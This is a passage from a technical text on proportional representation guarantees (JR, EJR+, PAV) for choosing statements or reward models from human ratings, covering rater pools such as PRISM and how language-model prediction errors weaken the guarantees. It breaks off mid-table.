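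### The people who rate language models

Companies and researchers collect human judgments to train language models, and the data show who supplied them. To compare these pools with the bounds, suppose an organiser wants to choose five of 100 candidates with the greedy coverage rule. If n random raters each judged all 100, the rule would guarantee representation, with 95% probability, to every group that agrees on a candidate and makes up at least

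1/6 + 3.63/√n

of the population. For 1,000 raters this is 28.2%, an improvement on the 34.1% for choosing the highest coverage. The last column of the table gives this best case for pools of the same size as the real ones.

| Collection | Recruitment | People | Judgments per person | Smallest protected group, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | crowdwork platform | 1,500 | median of 19 comparisons | 26.0% |
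| PRISM, US or UK sample | same platform, matched to census | about 300 each | as above | 37.6% |
| Community Alignment | data-labelling platform | 3,603 | median of 67 comparisons | 22.7% |
| Community Alignment, balanced part | same, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 2,215 | not given separately | 24.4% |
| Survey published with Community Alignment | polling company, nationally representative | 15,000 | 20 choices | 19.6% |
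| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults | roughly 1,000 | votes on some of the statements | 28.2% |

Full JR with five seats requires protecting groups of 20%, and only the survey is large enough for that. But the real data contain no complete ballots on 100 shared candidates, so the guarantee each pool can support depends on which candidates its members judged.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. The pool still leans white, Western and educated. Because participants wrote their own prompts, they didn't judge the same responses, so the only candidates they have in common are the models. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. If all 300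 people in a national sample had rated every model, and a score above some cutoff counted as approval, a committee of five models could be guaranteed to represent groups of about a third of the population.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew small groups from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others. Groups of 100 men tended to make worse picks for the whole sample than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make better picks for the whole sample, but worse ones for participants who were not white. A pick can therefore be better on average but worse for a minority, which is the kind of loss JR limits.

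Community Alignment, a dataset collected by Meta, has more judgments on shared options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who repeatedly chose the best of four responses. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same four responses. An older dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, but it can't be used to test JR because each prompt had only one rater and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice.

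With ten raters per prompt, we can see that people disagree but can't measure by how much. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the share of people who prefer a given response is within 43 percentage points of the share among the raters. If we treat each person's choice as an approval ballot listing one response, we need 92 raters to select two of the four responses with a JR guarantee.

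The accompanying survey does reach that number. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, and each person judged four responses to each of 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. If the national samples are equal in size, about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt. When two of the four responses are selected, 166 raters per prompt are enough to satisfy JR on all 60 prompts at once with 95% probability. When three are selected, 661 are enough. Selecting two also leaves room for bias, because the quota gap is 16.7 percentage points. Even if τ were five points, 337 raters would be enough. The samples match each country only on demographics, but a modest mismatch in opinion would not undo the guarantee.

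Representation also depends on which responses people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards religious and traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. In sets without such a response, people who want one have nothing to approve, so a committee can satisfy JR without representing them.

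*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the Polis project mentioned at the start, in which US adults helped draft principles for a language model. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), the team selected guidelines by participants' votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. The 28.2% in the table would apply only if the team had used greedy coverage instead. The rewriting adds another uncertainty, because people voted on the original wording.

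*CommunityBench* (2026) had three expert annotators compare responses on behalf of online communities instead of sampling the communities' members. The annotators worked from a written profile of each community and were told to set their own views aside. All three judged every item, but adding more items would not make the annotators a sample of the members. Their answers measure how well a response fits the profile, so a guarantee for the members would also require evidence that the profile is accurate.

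### Several reward models instead of one

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses people prefer. A single reward model ranks every pair of responses one way, even if raters split 60 to 40. In PRISM's US sample, participants who saw the most popular model beside three others chose it only 45% of the time, so picking a single winner leaves many people with something they like less.

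*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted ensemble. If 70% of raters prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between these two shares over random pairs of responses. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of ten percentage points. Developers can train one language model for each reward model. They can then show users several answers, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

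The ensemble can be small. Suppose each rater's preferences fit some reward function, and we draw K raters at random and weight their functions equally. For a pair on which a share p prefers the first response, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/K, which is at most 1/(4K). Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has a squared error of at most 0.01. Finding a good ensemble from data is harder. Even with one prompt and every share known exactly, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard.

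In practice, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add reward models one at a time and train each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the raters' shares on new prompts more closely than any single reward model could. Three of the datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 human raters per pair, and the fourth used scores from other models instead of human ratings.

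So few raters per pair can be enough because of how the noise enters. With n raters, the observed share differs from the true one by chance, which adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's measured error. The noise therefore doesn't favour one ensemble over another, and the number of pairs matters more. The generalisation theorem limits how far the measured error, apart from this constant, can be from the true one. For N random pairs, the limit is of order

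√(D · log(N/D) / N), where D is of order kd · log(kd)

Here k is the number of reward models and d is the VC dimension of the comparisons they can make. With the theorem's constants, eight reward models with d = 10 would need about 73 million pairs to bring the limit down to 0.05, but the largest of the four datasets has 263,256. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the good results on new prompts at this scale, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

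The theorem also assumes that the raters for each pair are drawn at random from the population. If they come from a different pool, each of the pool's shares can differ from the population's by up to τ, and the typical error grows by at most the same amount. For example, if τ is ten points, an ensemble that is off by ten points from the pool's shares could be off by twenty from the population's.

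Huang, Kehne and Yang call this "a distinct notion of proportionality", and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee JR. Suppose 90% of people agree on every pair and the other 10% always prefer the opposite. An ensemble that contains only the majority's reward function is off by ten points on each pair, so its calibration error is only 0.1² = 0.01. With ten seats, the ignored 10% make up a full quota. If the two groups disagreed on only a fifth of the pairs, the error would be 0.002.

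A further theorem shows that the developer can remove reward functions that disagree with most people far more than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. This is meant to exclude extreme views. In the same example, the majority's function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's 90%. A developer who removes functions that disagree more than five times as often as the best one would therefore remove the minority's.

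Even with perfect calibration, the reward functions' top choices can leave out a group's favourite response. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, so that every pair splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward functions that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B also split evenly on every pair. But their top choices are B and C, which leaves out A, the favourite of half the population, even though half is a full quota for two seats. To distinguish these cases, raters need to rank several responses or choose the best of them.

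## How wrong predictions weaken the guarantee

Suppose that a model predicts the ballot of every voter in the population, so there is no sampling error. There are ten seats and 100 candidates, and a tenth of the voters approve only candidate c. The model misses exactly these approvals and gets everything else right. It is wrong about one candidate in a hundred for one voter in ten, so 99.9% of its predictions are correct. But c has no supporters on the predicted ballots, so a rule can give all ten seats to other candidates and fail JR on the true ballots.

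Far fewer mistakes can be enough. Suppose the other 90% of voters form ten equal groups, each supporting a single, different candidate. Candidate c then has 10% of the voters and each of the others has 9%. If the model moves one in eleven of c's supporters to the other groups, spread evenly, all eleven candidates have the same predicted support. With only ten seats, one candidate is left out, and based on the predicted ballots it could be c. Each misplaced voter accounts for two wrong predictions, a missed approval and a false one, so 99.98% of the predictions are still correct.

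Accuracy is a poor guide here because it gives every voter-candidate pair the same weight, and most pairs are easy to predict. In the second profile, each voter approves one candidate in a hundred, so a model that predicts an empty ballot for everybody is 99% accurate but gives no information about which candidates each voter approves.

### Errors spread evenly over voters and candidates

The same number of mistakes does much less harm if the mistakes are random. Suppose each prediction is wrong independently with probability ρ. A voter who approves c and no committee member still appears that way if the predictions for c and all k members are correct, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)^(k+1). So in a large population, at least this fraction of any candidate's unrepresented supporters still appear to be unrepresented supporters in the predictions, whichever committee the rule picks.

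On the predicted ballots, PAV never leaves any candidate with more than 1/(k+1) of the voters as unrepresented supporters. The true share is therefore at most

1 / ((k+1) · (1 − ρ)^(k+1))

and every larger group that agrees on a candidate is safe.

| Share of predictions that are correct | Five seats: groups above | Ten seats: groups above |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
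| 95% | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| 85% | 44.2% | 54.3% |

Full JR requires protecting groups of 20% of voters when there are five seats and 10% when there are ten. With random errors, it still holds if at most 3.0% of predictions are wrong for five seats, or 0.86% for ten. That is nearly fifty times the error rate at which c lost its seat in the second example. At 85% accuracy, the guarantee is weaker for ten seats than for five, because each additional member is another candidate for whom the model may wrongly predict a voter's approval.

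Independence is a strong assumption, because a model may make the same mistake about the same person in every run, and taking the majority would not correct it. If the runs were independent and each were wrong 15% of the time, a majority of five runs would be wrong only 2.7% of the time.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found this pattern when they had two language models predict how respondents to a US election survey had voted in three presidential elections. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their predicted vote shares within some demographic groups were off by ten points or more. Repeating the queries did not reduce these errors, and instructing the models to be fair could double the error for a group. A ten-point error in a group that makes up 30% of the electorate misplaces three points of the whole electorate,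 which is close to the quota gap of 3.3 points with five seats.

### Errors that gather on one candidate

Errors can also be concentrated on one candidate. Suppose the model predicts that everyone approves a bland statement b, which nobody actually approves. With 100 candidates and no other errors, the model makes one mistake per voter and is 99% accurate. Every committee that contains b satisfies JR on the predicted ballots, because every voter seems to approve at least one member. The greedy coverage rule picks b first, which leaves no voter unrepresented on those ballots, so it may fill the other seats arbitrarily.

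Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) observed in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. To counter this, they had the model also score how much of a person's own view a statement reflected, and lowered the rating when details were missing.

Such a phantom member weakens EJR+ less than JR. If the model is wrong only about b, each voter appears to approve one more committee member than they really do. EJR+ on the predicted ballots entitles a group of two quotas to two members, so at least one voter in the group really approves a committee member. The committee therefore still satisfies relaxed JR with α = 0.5 on the true ballots.

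A committee that passes the test on predicted ballots can fail JR in reality only if the model misses approvals of a candidate outside the committee or predicts false approvals of a member. The opposite mistakes, false approvals of an outsider and missed approvals of a member, make a group look worse represented than it is. An organiser assessing a model still can't ignore false approvals of outsiders, because the rule has not yet chosen the committee and candidates whose support the model overstates are more likely to be chosen.

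### Counting wrong ballots instead of wrong predictions

If we assume nothing about where the mistakes fall, the guarantee has to depend on the share of voters whose predicted ballot contains any mistake. Call this share η. Correcting the wrong ballots changes the size of any group by at most η, so the argument for a biased pool applies with η in place of τ. A committee that satisfies EJR+ at quota q on the predicted ballots satisfies it at quota q + η on the true ones.

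The error again counts only once, however many seats a group can claim. On the predicted ballots, PAV ensures that at most ℓ/(k+1) of the voters approve a common candidate outside the committee and fewer than ℓ of its members. A violation requires ℓ/k of the voters, so the room for error is ℓ quota gaps, and the smallest groups with a claim lose their protection first. With ten seats, wrong ballots for just over 0.9% of voters can break the guarantee for a group entitled to one seat, while breaking it for a group entitled to three seats takes three times as many.

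The bound can't be improved for those groups. In the second example, the model misplaced one in eleven of c's supporters. Those misplaced supporters make up 0.91% of all voters, which is exactly the quota gap for ten seats.

For a particular model, however, η can be far too pessimistic. JR depends only on how many people hold each ballot, so a model that swaps two voters' ballots gets both wrong without affecting JR. Because such mistakes cancel out, the total variation distance between the distributions of predicted and true ballots can replace η. Or the model may make one random mistake on every ballot. Then η is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing, although the table above shows that ten seats still protect groups above about 10.2%. To use either of these better bounds, the organiser needs evidence about how the errors are distributed, which a single accuracy figure does not provide.

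### One budget for three kinds of error

Sampling, recruitment and prediction all draw on the same margin. Suppose raters come from a pool whose ballots differ from the population's by τ, a model predicts the ballots, and a share η of the pool's predicted ballots are wrong. Let ε be the largest error in any of the shares that the rule estimates from its sample. A rule that meets the Droop threshold on the sampled, predicted ballots then satisfies JR and EJR+ for the population if

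ε + τ + η < 1/(k(k+1))

The right-hand side is 3.3 percentage points for five seats and 0.9 for ten. Only ε shrinks when more people take part.

With five seats, 100 candidates, one point of pool bias and one point of prediction error, 1.3 points remain for sampling error. The greedy coverage rule then needs about 74,200 voters for JR, compared with 11,900 when sampling is the only source of error. A second point of prediction error raises the requirement to 1.19 million. With ten seats, one point of either pool bias or prediction error exceeds the whole error budget.

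Relaxed JR tolerates more error. The next table gives the number of voters the greedy coverage rule needs at δ = 0.05, with one point allowed for pool bias and two for wrong ballots.

| Promise | Five seats: total room | Voters | Ten seats: total room | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JR | 3.3 points | 1.19 million | 0.9 points | no number is enough |
| Relaxed JR, α = 0.8 | 8.3 points | 4,600 | 3.4 points | 1.16 million |
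| Relaxed JR, α = 0.5 | 23.3 points | 320 | 10.9 points | 3,100 |

An organiser who relies on predictions gains more from promising less, or from choosing fewer seats, than from adding voters.

The sum assumes that all three errors work against the same group. They may partly cancel, but an organiser who doesn't know their direction can't rely on that. The budget also covers the least favourable population, so a committee that has already been chosen can often tolerate more errors. In the original example of 300 voters, every supporter of C or E approves at least one member of the committee {A, B, D}. The general bound for three seats tolerates 24 wrong ballots, but this committee would still satisfy EJR+ after any 99, because every count in the EJR+ test is at least 100 voters short of a violation.

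Stating the guarantee with an adjustable quota lets it weaken gradually instead of either holding or failing. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) gives a similar result for ordinary elections in which voters use a poll that may be wrong to help decide whom to approve. It bounds metric distortion, which compares how far the winner is from the voters with how far the best candidate is, and the bound changes continuously with the poll's error. This bound concerns the quality of the outcome as a whole and gives minorities no guarantee.

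### How many wrong ballots a PAV committee withstands

Another way to tolerate errors is to search longer for a good committee. Local search for PAV already guarantees EJR with a swap threshold of 1/k², and *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) proves the same for EJR+. In *Properties of Local Search PAV*, Kraiczy and Elkind (2023) lower the threshold to 1/(sk²), with s greater than 1, and show that the longer search increases robustness.

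Their argument rests on how little one voter can do. Any single swap changes a voter's score by at most 1, up or down. If every swap gains less than 1/(sk²) on average, it takes many new or missing voters before some swap gains 1/k². Kraiczy and Elkind prove that the committee still passes the 1/k² test, and so still satisfies EJR, after anyone adds or deletes up to

(s − 1) / (s(k² + 1))

of the voters. With five seats this is 1.9% for s = 2 and 3.5% for s = 10, and it can't exceed 3.8%. With ten seats the ceiling is just under 1%. The price is running time. For five seats, the limit on the number of swaps rises from 57 to about 570 when s is 10.

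A wrong ballot amounts to deleting one voter and adding another, so the allowance for wrong ballots is about half as large. For five seats and s = 10, it is 1.8%. If the organiser wants only EJR+, counting the affected voters directly, as above, gives 3.0% for the same committee. Within the 1.8% allowance, the committee satisfies EJR+ and also keeps the guaranteed average number of approved members, and no group can use its proportional share of seats to more than double the number of approved members for each of its voters.

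The theorem's limit on changes is measured in voters, but Kehne summarises it as a 1/k² share of the approvals, which is too loose. In the first example, suppose the 90% who don't support c approve twelve candidates each. The approvals for c are then 0.9% of all approvals, which is less than 1/k² = 1%, but losing them still leaves a full quota without its only representative.

Wrong predictions can change the committee much more easily than they can break the guarantee. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) shows that for the rules it studies, a minimal change to the votes can replace every member. If two sets of ten nearly identical candidates are tied, one wrong prediction may decide between them, and both committees may satisfy EJR+. The overlap between the committee chosen from predictions and the one chosen from real ballots is therefore a poor measure of the harm to representation.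 Even when the overlap is large, replacing a single member can leave a full quota of raters with no representative.

### Ratings that may be off by several levels

Approval ballots allow only two answers, so a prediction is either right or wrong. But agreement with a statement usually comes in degrees, and a model that predicts "agree" for someone who strongly agrees has made a smaller mistake than one that predicts "disagree". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia analyze how such errors affect balanced justified representation, which Fish and colleagues could guarantee only if the model's answers were perfect.

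Utilities are now integer levels from 1 to r, and each statement has a cost, such as its length in words. The slate's total cost cannot exceed a budget B, and a group with a given share of the participants controls the same share of the budget. If 100 participants share 200 words, ten people can claim a statement of 20 words. When every statement costs 1, B is the number of seats k.

A discriminative query is β-accurate if the utility it returns is never more than β levels from the true one. The generative query differs slightly from the version described earlier. It takes a group, a level v and a maximum cost x. A perfect query returns the statement, among those that cost at most x, that the largest number of people in the group rate at level v or higher. An imperfect one is (γ, δ, μ)-accurate if the returned statement costs at most x and

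number who rate it at v − δ or higher ≥ γ · (largest number who rate any statement costing at most μx at v or higher)

with μx rounded up. This δ is an error in utility, unrelated to the failure probability that δ stands for elsewhere.

| Symbol | What can go wrong | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| β | the predicted rating is too high or too low | 0 |
| γ | the new statement has fewer supporters than the best one would | 1 |
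| δ | its supporters like it less than requested | 0 |
| μ | the search covers only statements cheaper than the limit | 1 |

Boehmer and colleagues included μ because GPT-4o, the model they used, often wrote fewer words than the limit allowed.

The process starts with the highest level, r, as the required level, and with all participants unassigned.

1. Take the lowest cost limit, starting from 1, that the remaining budget allows.
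2. Send the unassigned participants to the generative query several times, once for the required level and once for every level above it.
3. Use discriminative queries to find who appears to rate each new statement at the required level or higher, and take the statement with the most such supporters.
4. If they control enough of the budget to pay for it, add it to the slate. Assign it to as many of them as its cost requires, choosing those with the highest predicted ratings, and repeat from step 2. If they don't, raise the cost limit and try again.
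5. When no affordable cost limit works any more, lower the required level by one and return to step 1.

At level 1 everyone accepts any statement, so the process ends with everybody assigned. It doesn't need to know how large the errors are.

The guarantee weakens in two ways. First, the minimum group size is 1/(γμ) times what it would be with perfect queries. Second, if all members of a large enough group rate some affordable statement at θ or higher, at least one of them is guaranteed to be assigned a statement they rate at θ − (2β + δ) or higher, instead of θ or higher.

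On a scale from 1 to 6 with β = δ = 1, the loss is three levels. A group that agrees on a statement worth 6 to each member is guaranteed that at least one of them gets at least a 3. A group whose best common statement is worth 4 is guaranteed only a 1, the lowest possible rating. If β rises to 2, no group is guaranteed more than that. The errors in γ and μ instead increase the number of members a group needs before it has a claim, by 38% when both are 0.85.

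### Why the rating error counts twice

To keep the proof short, assume that all statements cost the same and that γ and μ are 1. Suppose a full quota of participants rate the same statement at θ or higher, and none of them has been assigned by the time the required level falls to θ − β − δ.

One of the generative queries is for a statement at level θ. At least a quota of the remaining participants could be satisfied at that level, so the query returns a statement that at least a quota of them rate at θ − δ or higher. The discriminative queries may understate each of these ratings by up to β, so the predicted ratings are still at least θ − δ − β. That meets the required level, so the process adds the statement to the slate. As long as the whole group is unassigned, the process can repeat this step, so it can't move to a lower level until it has assigned someone from the group.

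That person was assigned a statement with a predicted rating of at least θ − β − δ. This prediction may be too high by β, so the true rating can be as low as θ − 2β − δ.

One β arises because the process must lower its standard far enough to count real supporters whose support the model underestimates. The other arises because the lower standard also admits people whose support the model overestimates. The error δ enters only once, when the model writes the statement.

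The proof also shows why step 2 includes queries for statements at higher levels than the one required. Querying only the required level would take fewer queries, but the model could then write a statement that its supporters rate exactly at that level and predict a lower rating from each of them. The process would find no supporters and discard the statement. This can happen at every level, until all participants end up with statements they rate at 1.

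The argument assumes that no rating error exceeds β, so even the worst prediction must meet this bound, not just the average one. It can be extended to allow some larger errors. Suppose a share η of the participants have at least one prediction that is off by more than β. If the group is larger than a quota by η, a full quota of recognisable supporters remains after setting aside everyone with such a prediction, and the rest of the proof applies to those who remain. These larger errors therefore raise the quota by at most η, as wrong approval ballots do.

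### Why no process can avoid the loss

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process could guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ. Their example is easiest to follow with β = δ = 1, eight statements to select and 16 participants, which makes a quota two people.

Every statement the model writes is worth 3 to some participants and 1 to everyone else. There are better statements, worth 4 to the same people, but δ = 1 allows the model to miss them. The model predicts that every participant would rate each of its statements 2. These predictions are 1-accurate because 2 is within one level of both 3 and 1, but they can't be used to tell who likes which statement. Whichever eight statements the process selects, two people may rate all eight at 1 even though there is a statement both would rate at 4. They lose three levels, which is 2β + δ.

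The example relies on a model that makes its mistakes in the most harmful way. It shows that no better guarantee can hold for every model within these error limits, but it does not imply that real models cause losses this large.

For the number of supporters, the match between promise and limit is less exact. With ten statements of equal cost and γ = 0.8, the process protects groups of 12.5%. Boehmer and colleagues show that no process can protect all groups of

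1/(kγ + 1)

which is 11.1% here. The difference comes from step 4, which accepts a statement only if it has a full quota of apparent supporters. The model may return a statement with slightly too few, and the process then overlooks a group of nearly 12.5%.

If γ is known and all statements cost the same, the process can lower its threshold and protect every group larger than 11.1%. With γ = 1, the limit is the Droop quota, as it is for approval ballots. The guarantee in the printed proposition is slightly too strong because it subtracts a small margin from the group size instead of adding it. With perfect queries, it would require k statements to serve k + 1 separate groups of equal size, which is impossible.

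### What random errors did in simulations

Boehmer and colleagues also introduced errors into an artificial population, where they could compute the true ratings. Each of 60 participants held one of five positions on each of five issues. A statement took a position on some of the issues and used one unit of a 15-unit budget for each. They ran 100 such populations for each setting.

With perfect queries, no slate violated the axiom. With β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 and errors drawn at random within those limits, slates from the full process violated it in 45 of the 100 populations, and slates from the cheaper version did in 65. When the errors were as damaging as the limits allowed, the numbers rose to 68 and 81. With β = δ = 2 and γ = μ = 0.7, every slate from the full process violated the axiom.

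These counts are for the original axiom, which makes no allowance for error. The violations were much smaller than the theorem permits, and participants' average utility under the milder random errors fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. The strict axiom may have failed so often partly because the population was small. Four people were enough to claim a statement on one issue, so a mistake about a single person could decide whether a group had a claim, and random errors had little chance to average out.

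The same researchers then built the process with GPT-4o and ran it on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 41 to 80 participants each time. For each slate, they drew 100 of the statements the model had written during the process and checked whether some group could have claimed that statement instead. Between 5% and 19% of them revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods, including asking the model directly for a proportional summary. A second, more elaborate set of GPT-4o prompts supplied the ratings that counted as true, and nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought of the slates. A misjudgment common to both sets of prompts would therefore not appear in these figures.

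## Predictions given as probabilities and ballots left partly blank

A model usually predicts a voter's approval as a probability, which then has to be turned into a yes or a no. The obvious method is rounding, which counts any probability of at least one half as an approval.

Suppose there are ten seats, and the model gives 30% of voters a probability of 0.4 of approving candidate c and everyone else a probability of 0. After rounding, c has no supporters. But if the probabilities are right, we should expect 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of voters to approve c, which exceeds the quota of 10%. If none of that 12% approves any committee member, the committee fails JR, but the rounded ballots don't show this.

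Rounding can also overstate a candidate's support. If every voter has a 0.6 probability of approving candidate a, the rounded ballots show unanimous approval, even though about 40% of voters, or four quotas, don't approve a. Electing a then hides unrepresented groups, just as electing the bland statement b did.

The organiser can avoid both errors by counting each voter with a 0.4 probability of support as 0.4 of a supporter, or by drawing each voter's ballot at random from the predicted probabilities. Both methods keep the expected shares correct.

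JR depends on the share of voters who approve c and no committee member, which can't be calculated from separate probabilities for each candidate. Suppose each voter in the 30% also has a 5% chance of approving each of the ten members. If approvals are independent, each of these voters approves c and no member with probability 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.24, so the expected share is 7.2% of the population, below the quota. But the same probabilities are compatible with any share from 0 to 12%, depending on how often voters who approve c also approve a member. The model therefore has to predict combinations of approvals.

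### When the expected share is a safe guide

The actual share of supporters can differ from the expected 12%. If voters' approvals are independent, the difference is usually small in a large population. With 100 voters, 30 of whom each have a 0.4 chance of approving c, the number who approve falls below the quota of ten about 18% of the time. With 1,000 voters and the same proportions, the risk of falling below the quota is under 1%, and with 10,000 it is negligible.

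Independence fails when the uncertainty in the predictions is about something the whole group has in common. The 30% might belong to a community that the model has little data on, so that all of them approve c with probability 0.4, and otherwise none do. The expected share is still 12%, but the actual share is either 30% or zero, however many voters there are.

Much weaker correlations also matter. If the approvals of any two members of the group have correlation r, the group's level of support is at least as uncertain as the average of 1/r independent voters. With r = 0.01, that is 100 voters, even if the group has a million members. The standard deviation of c's support is then about 1.5% of the population, more than the quota gap of 0.9 points for ten seats. The errors that Qi and colleagues found within demographic groups suggest that real predictions can behave this way.

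### Every way of filling in the blanks

An organiser who doesn't trust the probabilities can work out what follows from the known answers alone. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, study ballots that divide the candidates into approved, disapproved and unknown. A completion turns every unknown into an approval or a disapproval. A committee possibly satisfies JR if it satisfies JR under at least one completion, and necessarily satisfies JR if it does so under all of them.

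The paper considers three kinds of partial ballot. In three-valued approval, a voter may approve any subset of the candidates for whom their approval is unknown. In the linear model, we know how the voter ranks these candidates but not where approval stops, so a voter who approves one of them also approves all those ranked above it. The third model includes both as special cases and allows the ranking to be partial.

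To illustrate three-valued approval, suppose 30 voters fill three seats with the committee {A, B, D}. The quota is then ten voters.

| Voters | Committee members | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | approve A | any answer or blank | any answer or blank |
| 6 | approve none | approve | blank |
| 2 | approve none | disapprove | blank |
| 3 | approve none | blank | approve |
| 3 | approve none | blank | disapprove |

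The first 16 voters approve a member, so their other blanks don't matter. The remaining 14 voters left 14 blanks, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 completions, but we need to check only two.

In the most favourable completion, every blank for C and E becomes a disapproval, which leaves C with six unrepresented supporters and E with three. Both numbers are below ten, so the committee possibly satisfies JR. In the least favourable completion, every blank for C and E becomes an approval, which gives C twelve unrepresented supporters and E eleven. The committee therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy JR. If some voters had left committee members blank, the favourable completion would turn those blanks into approvals and the unfavourable one into disapprovals.

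Two completions are enough because each change to a ballot affects JR in a known direction. A committee that satisfies JR still satisfies it if a voter stops approving a candidate outside the committee, or switches to any ballot that includes a committee member. Imber and colleagues use this to show that both questions can be answered in polynomial time in all three models. In the linear model, the least favourable ballot includes the unknown candidates in order, up to but not including the first committee member.

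For three-valued approval, the same two completions are also enough to check EJR+, for the same reason. EJR remains hard to check, as it is on full ballots.

Deciding whether a committee could win is often harder than deciding whether it could satisfy JR. With three-valued ballots, deciding whether a given committee of two has the highest coverage under some completion is NP-complete. Filling in a blank to help the committee can also help rival committees, whereas JR does not compare committees.

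If a committee necessarily satisfies JR, the organiser can stop asking questions. But ballots as sparse as those in the Taiwanese Uber discussion can't establish this. Suppose every comment there received votes from the same share of participants, about 5.4%, and we select ten comments. For any other comment, at most 59% of participants voted on it or on one of the ten. The remaining participants, at least 41%, could all support it and none of the ten, so no committee necessarily satisfies JR. But at most 5.4% are known to support any given comment, which is less than a quota, so every committee possibly satisfies JR, and neither test distinguishes a good selection from a bad one.

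### The probability that a committee satisfies JR

With probabilities for the blanks, we can ask how likely a committee is to satisfy JR. Aziz, Kagita and colleagues (2024), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty*, analyse four ways to describe the uncertainty:

- The joint probability model lists complete sets of ballots for the whole electorate, with a probability for each set.
- The lottery model lists possible ballots for each voter, with a probability for each ballot, and treats voters as independent.
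- The candidate-probability model gives a separate probability for each voter and candidate, and treats all approvals as independent.
- The three-valued model is the special case in which every unknown approval has probability one half.

Only the joint model can represent uncertainty shared across voters. In the table, "easy" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means one is unlikely to exist.

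| Question | Joint | Lottery | Candidate probabilities | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this committee certain to satisfy JR? | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Could this committee satisfy JR? | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| How likely is this committee to satisfy JR? | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Is any committee certain to satisfy JR? | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Which committee is most likely to satisfy JR? | hard | hard | hard | hard |

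The first three questions are easy in the joint model only because its input already lists every possible set of ballots. Even when the list has just two entries, such as the predictions of two prediction models, deciding whether any committee satisfies JR under both is NP-complete. Such a committee may not exist. For example, if there is one seat, and one model predicts that everyone approves only A while the other predicts that everyone approves only B, every committee fails JR under at least one of the two predictions.

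In the example with 30 voters, the probability is easy to calculate because all the relevant blanks concern outsiders. If each blank is an approval with probability one half, C reaches ten unrepresented supporters when at least four of its six blanks are approvals, which has probability 22/64. E needs seven of its eight, which has probability 9/256. The committee therefore satisfies JR with probability

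(1 − 22/64) · (1 − 9/256) ≈ 0.63

Aziz, Kagita and colleagues give this method for probabilities of one half, but it also works when the probabilities differ. A later paper, *Social Welfare Maximization in Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (Aziz, Guo and colleagues, 2025), gives the step this requires, which is to add uncertain approvals one at a time and update the probability of each possible total.

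Blanks for committee members make exact calculation much harder, because a single approval of a member can remove a voter from the unrepresented supporters of several outsiders at once. One uncertain member is enough to prove this. Suppose the quota is two voters, both voters in each of certain pairs approve an outsider that nobody else approves, and everyone's opinion of one committee member is unknown. Nobody approves any other member. The committee then satisfies JR exactly when at least one voter in every pair approves the uncertain member. Counting the ways this can happen is the same as counting the vertex covers of a network, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

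An organiser can estimate the probability by simulation. Each run draws a full set of ballots from the model and checks the committee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. About 4,400 runs give the same accuracy and confidence for all 75 million committees of five from 100 candidates simultaneously, although checking that many committees would still take a long time.

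The result depends heavily on the probabilities. Voters usually leave a candidate blank because nobody asked them about that candidate, which is no reason to think they are equally likely to approve or disapprove. If each blank in the example is an approval with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, the committee satisfies JR with probability 98%. If the six voters who left C blank also all have the same opinion of C, this falls to 80%, because all six then approve C with probability 0.2.

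### Certain, likely or true on average

A third guarantee is that JR holds on average. For each candidate outside the committee, the probability that a voter approves that candidate and no committee member, averaged over all voters, must be below 1/k. This is Kehne's definition of JR for a probability distribution over ballots, applied to the average of the voters' predicted distributions.

| Promise | Does such a committee always exist? | What the predictions must get right |
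|---|---|---|
| JR under every completion | no | nothing, if the known answers are correct |
| JR with probability at least 95% | no | combinations of approvals, and how voters' errors are linked |
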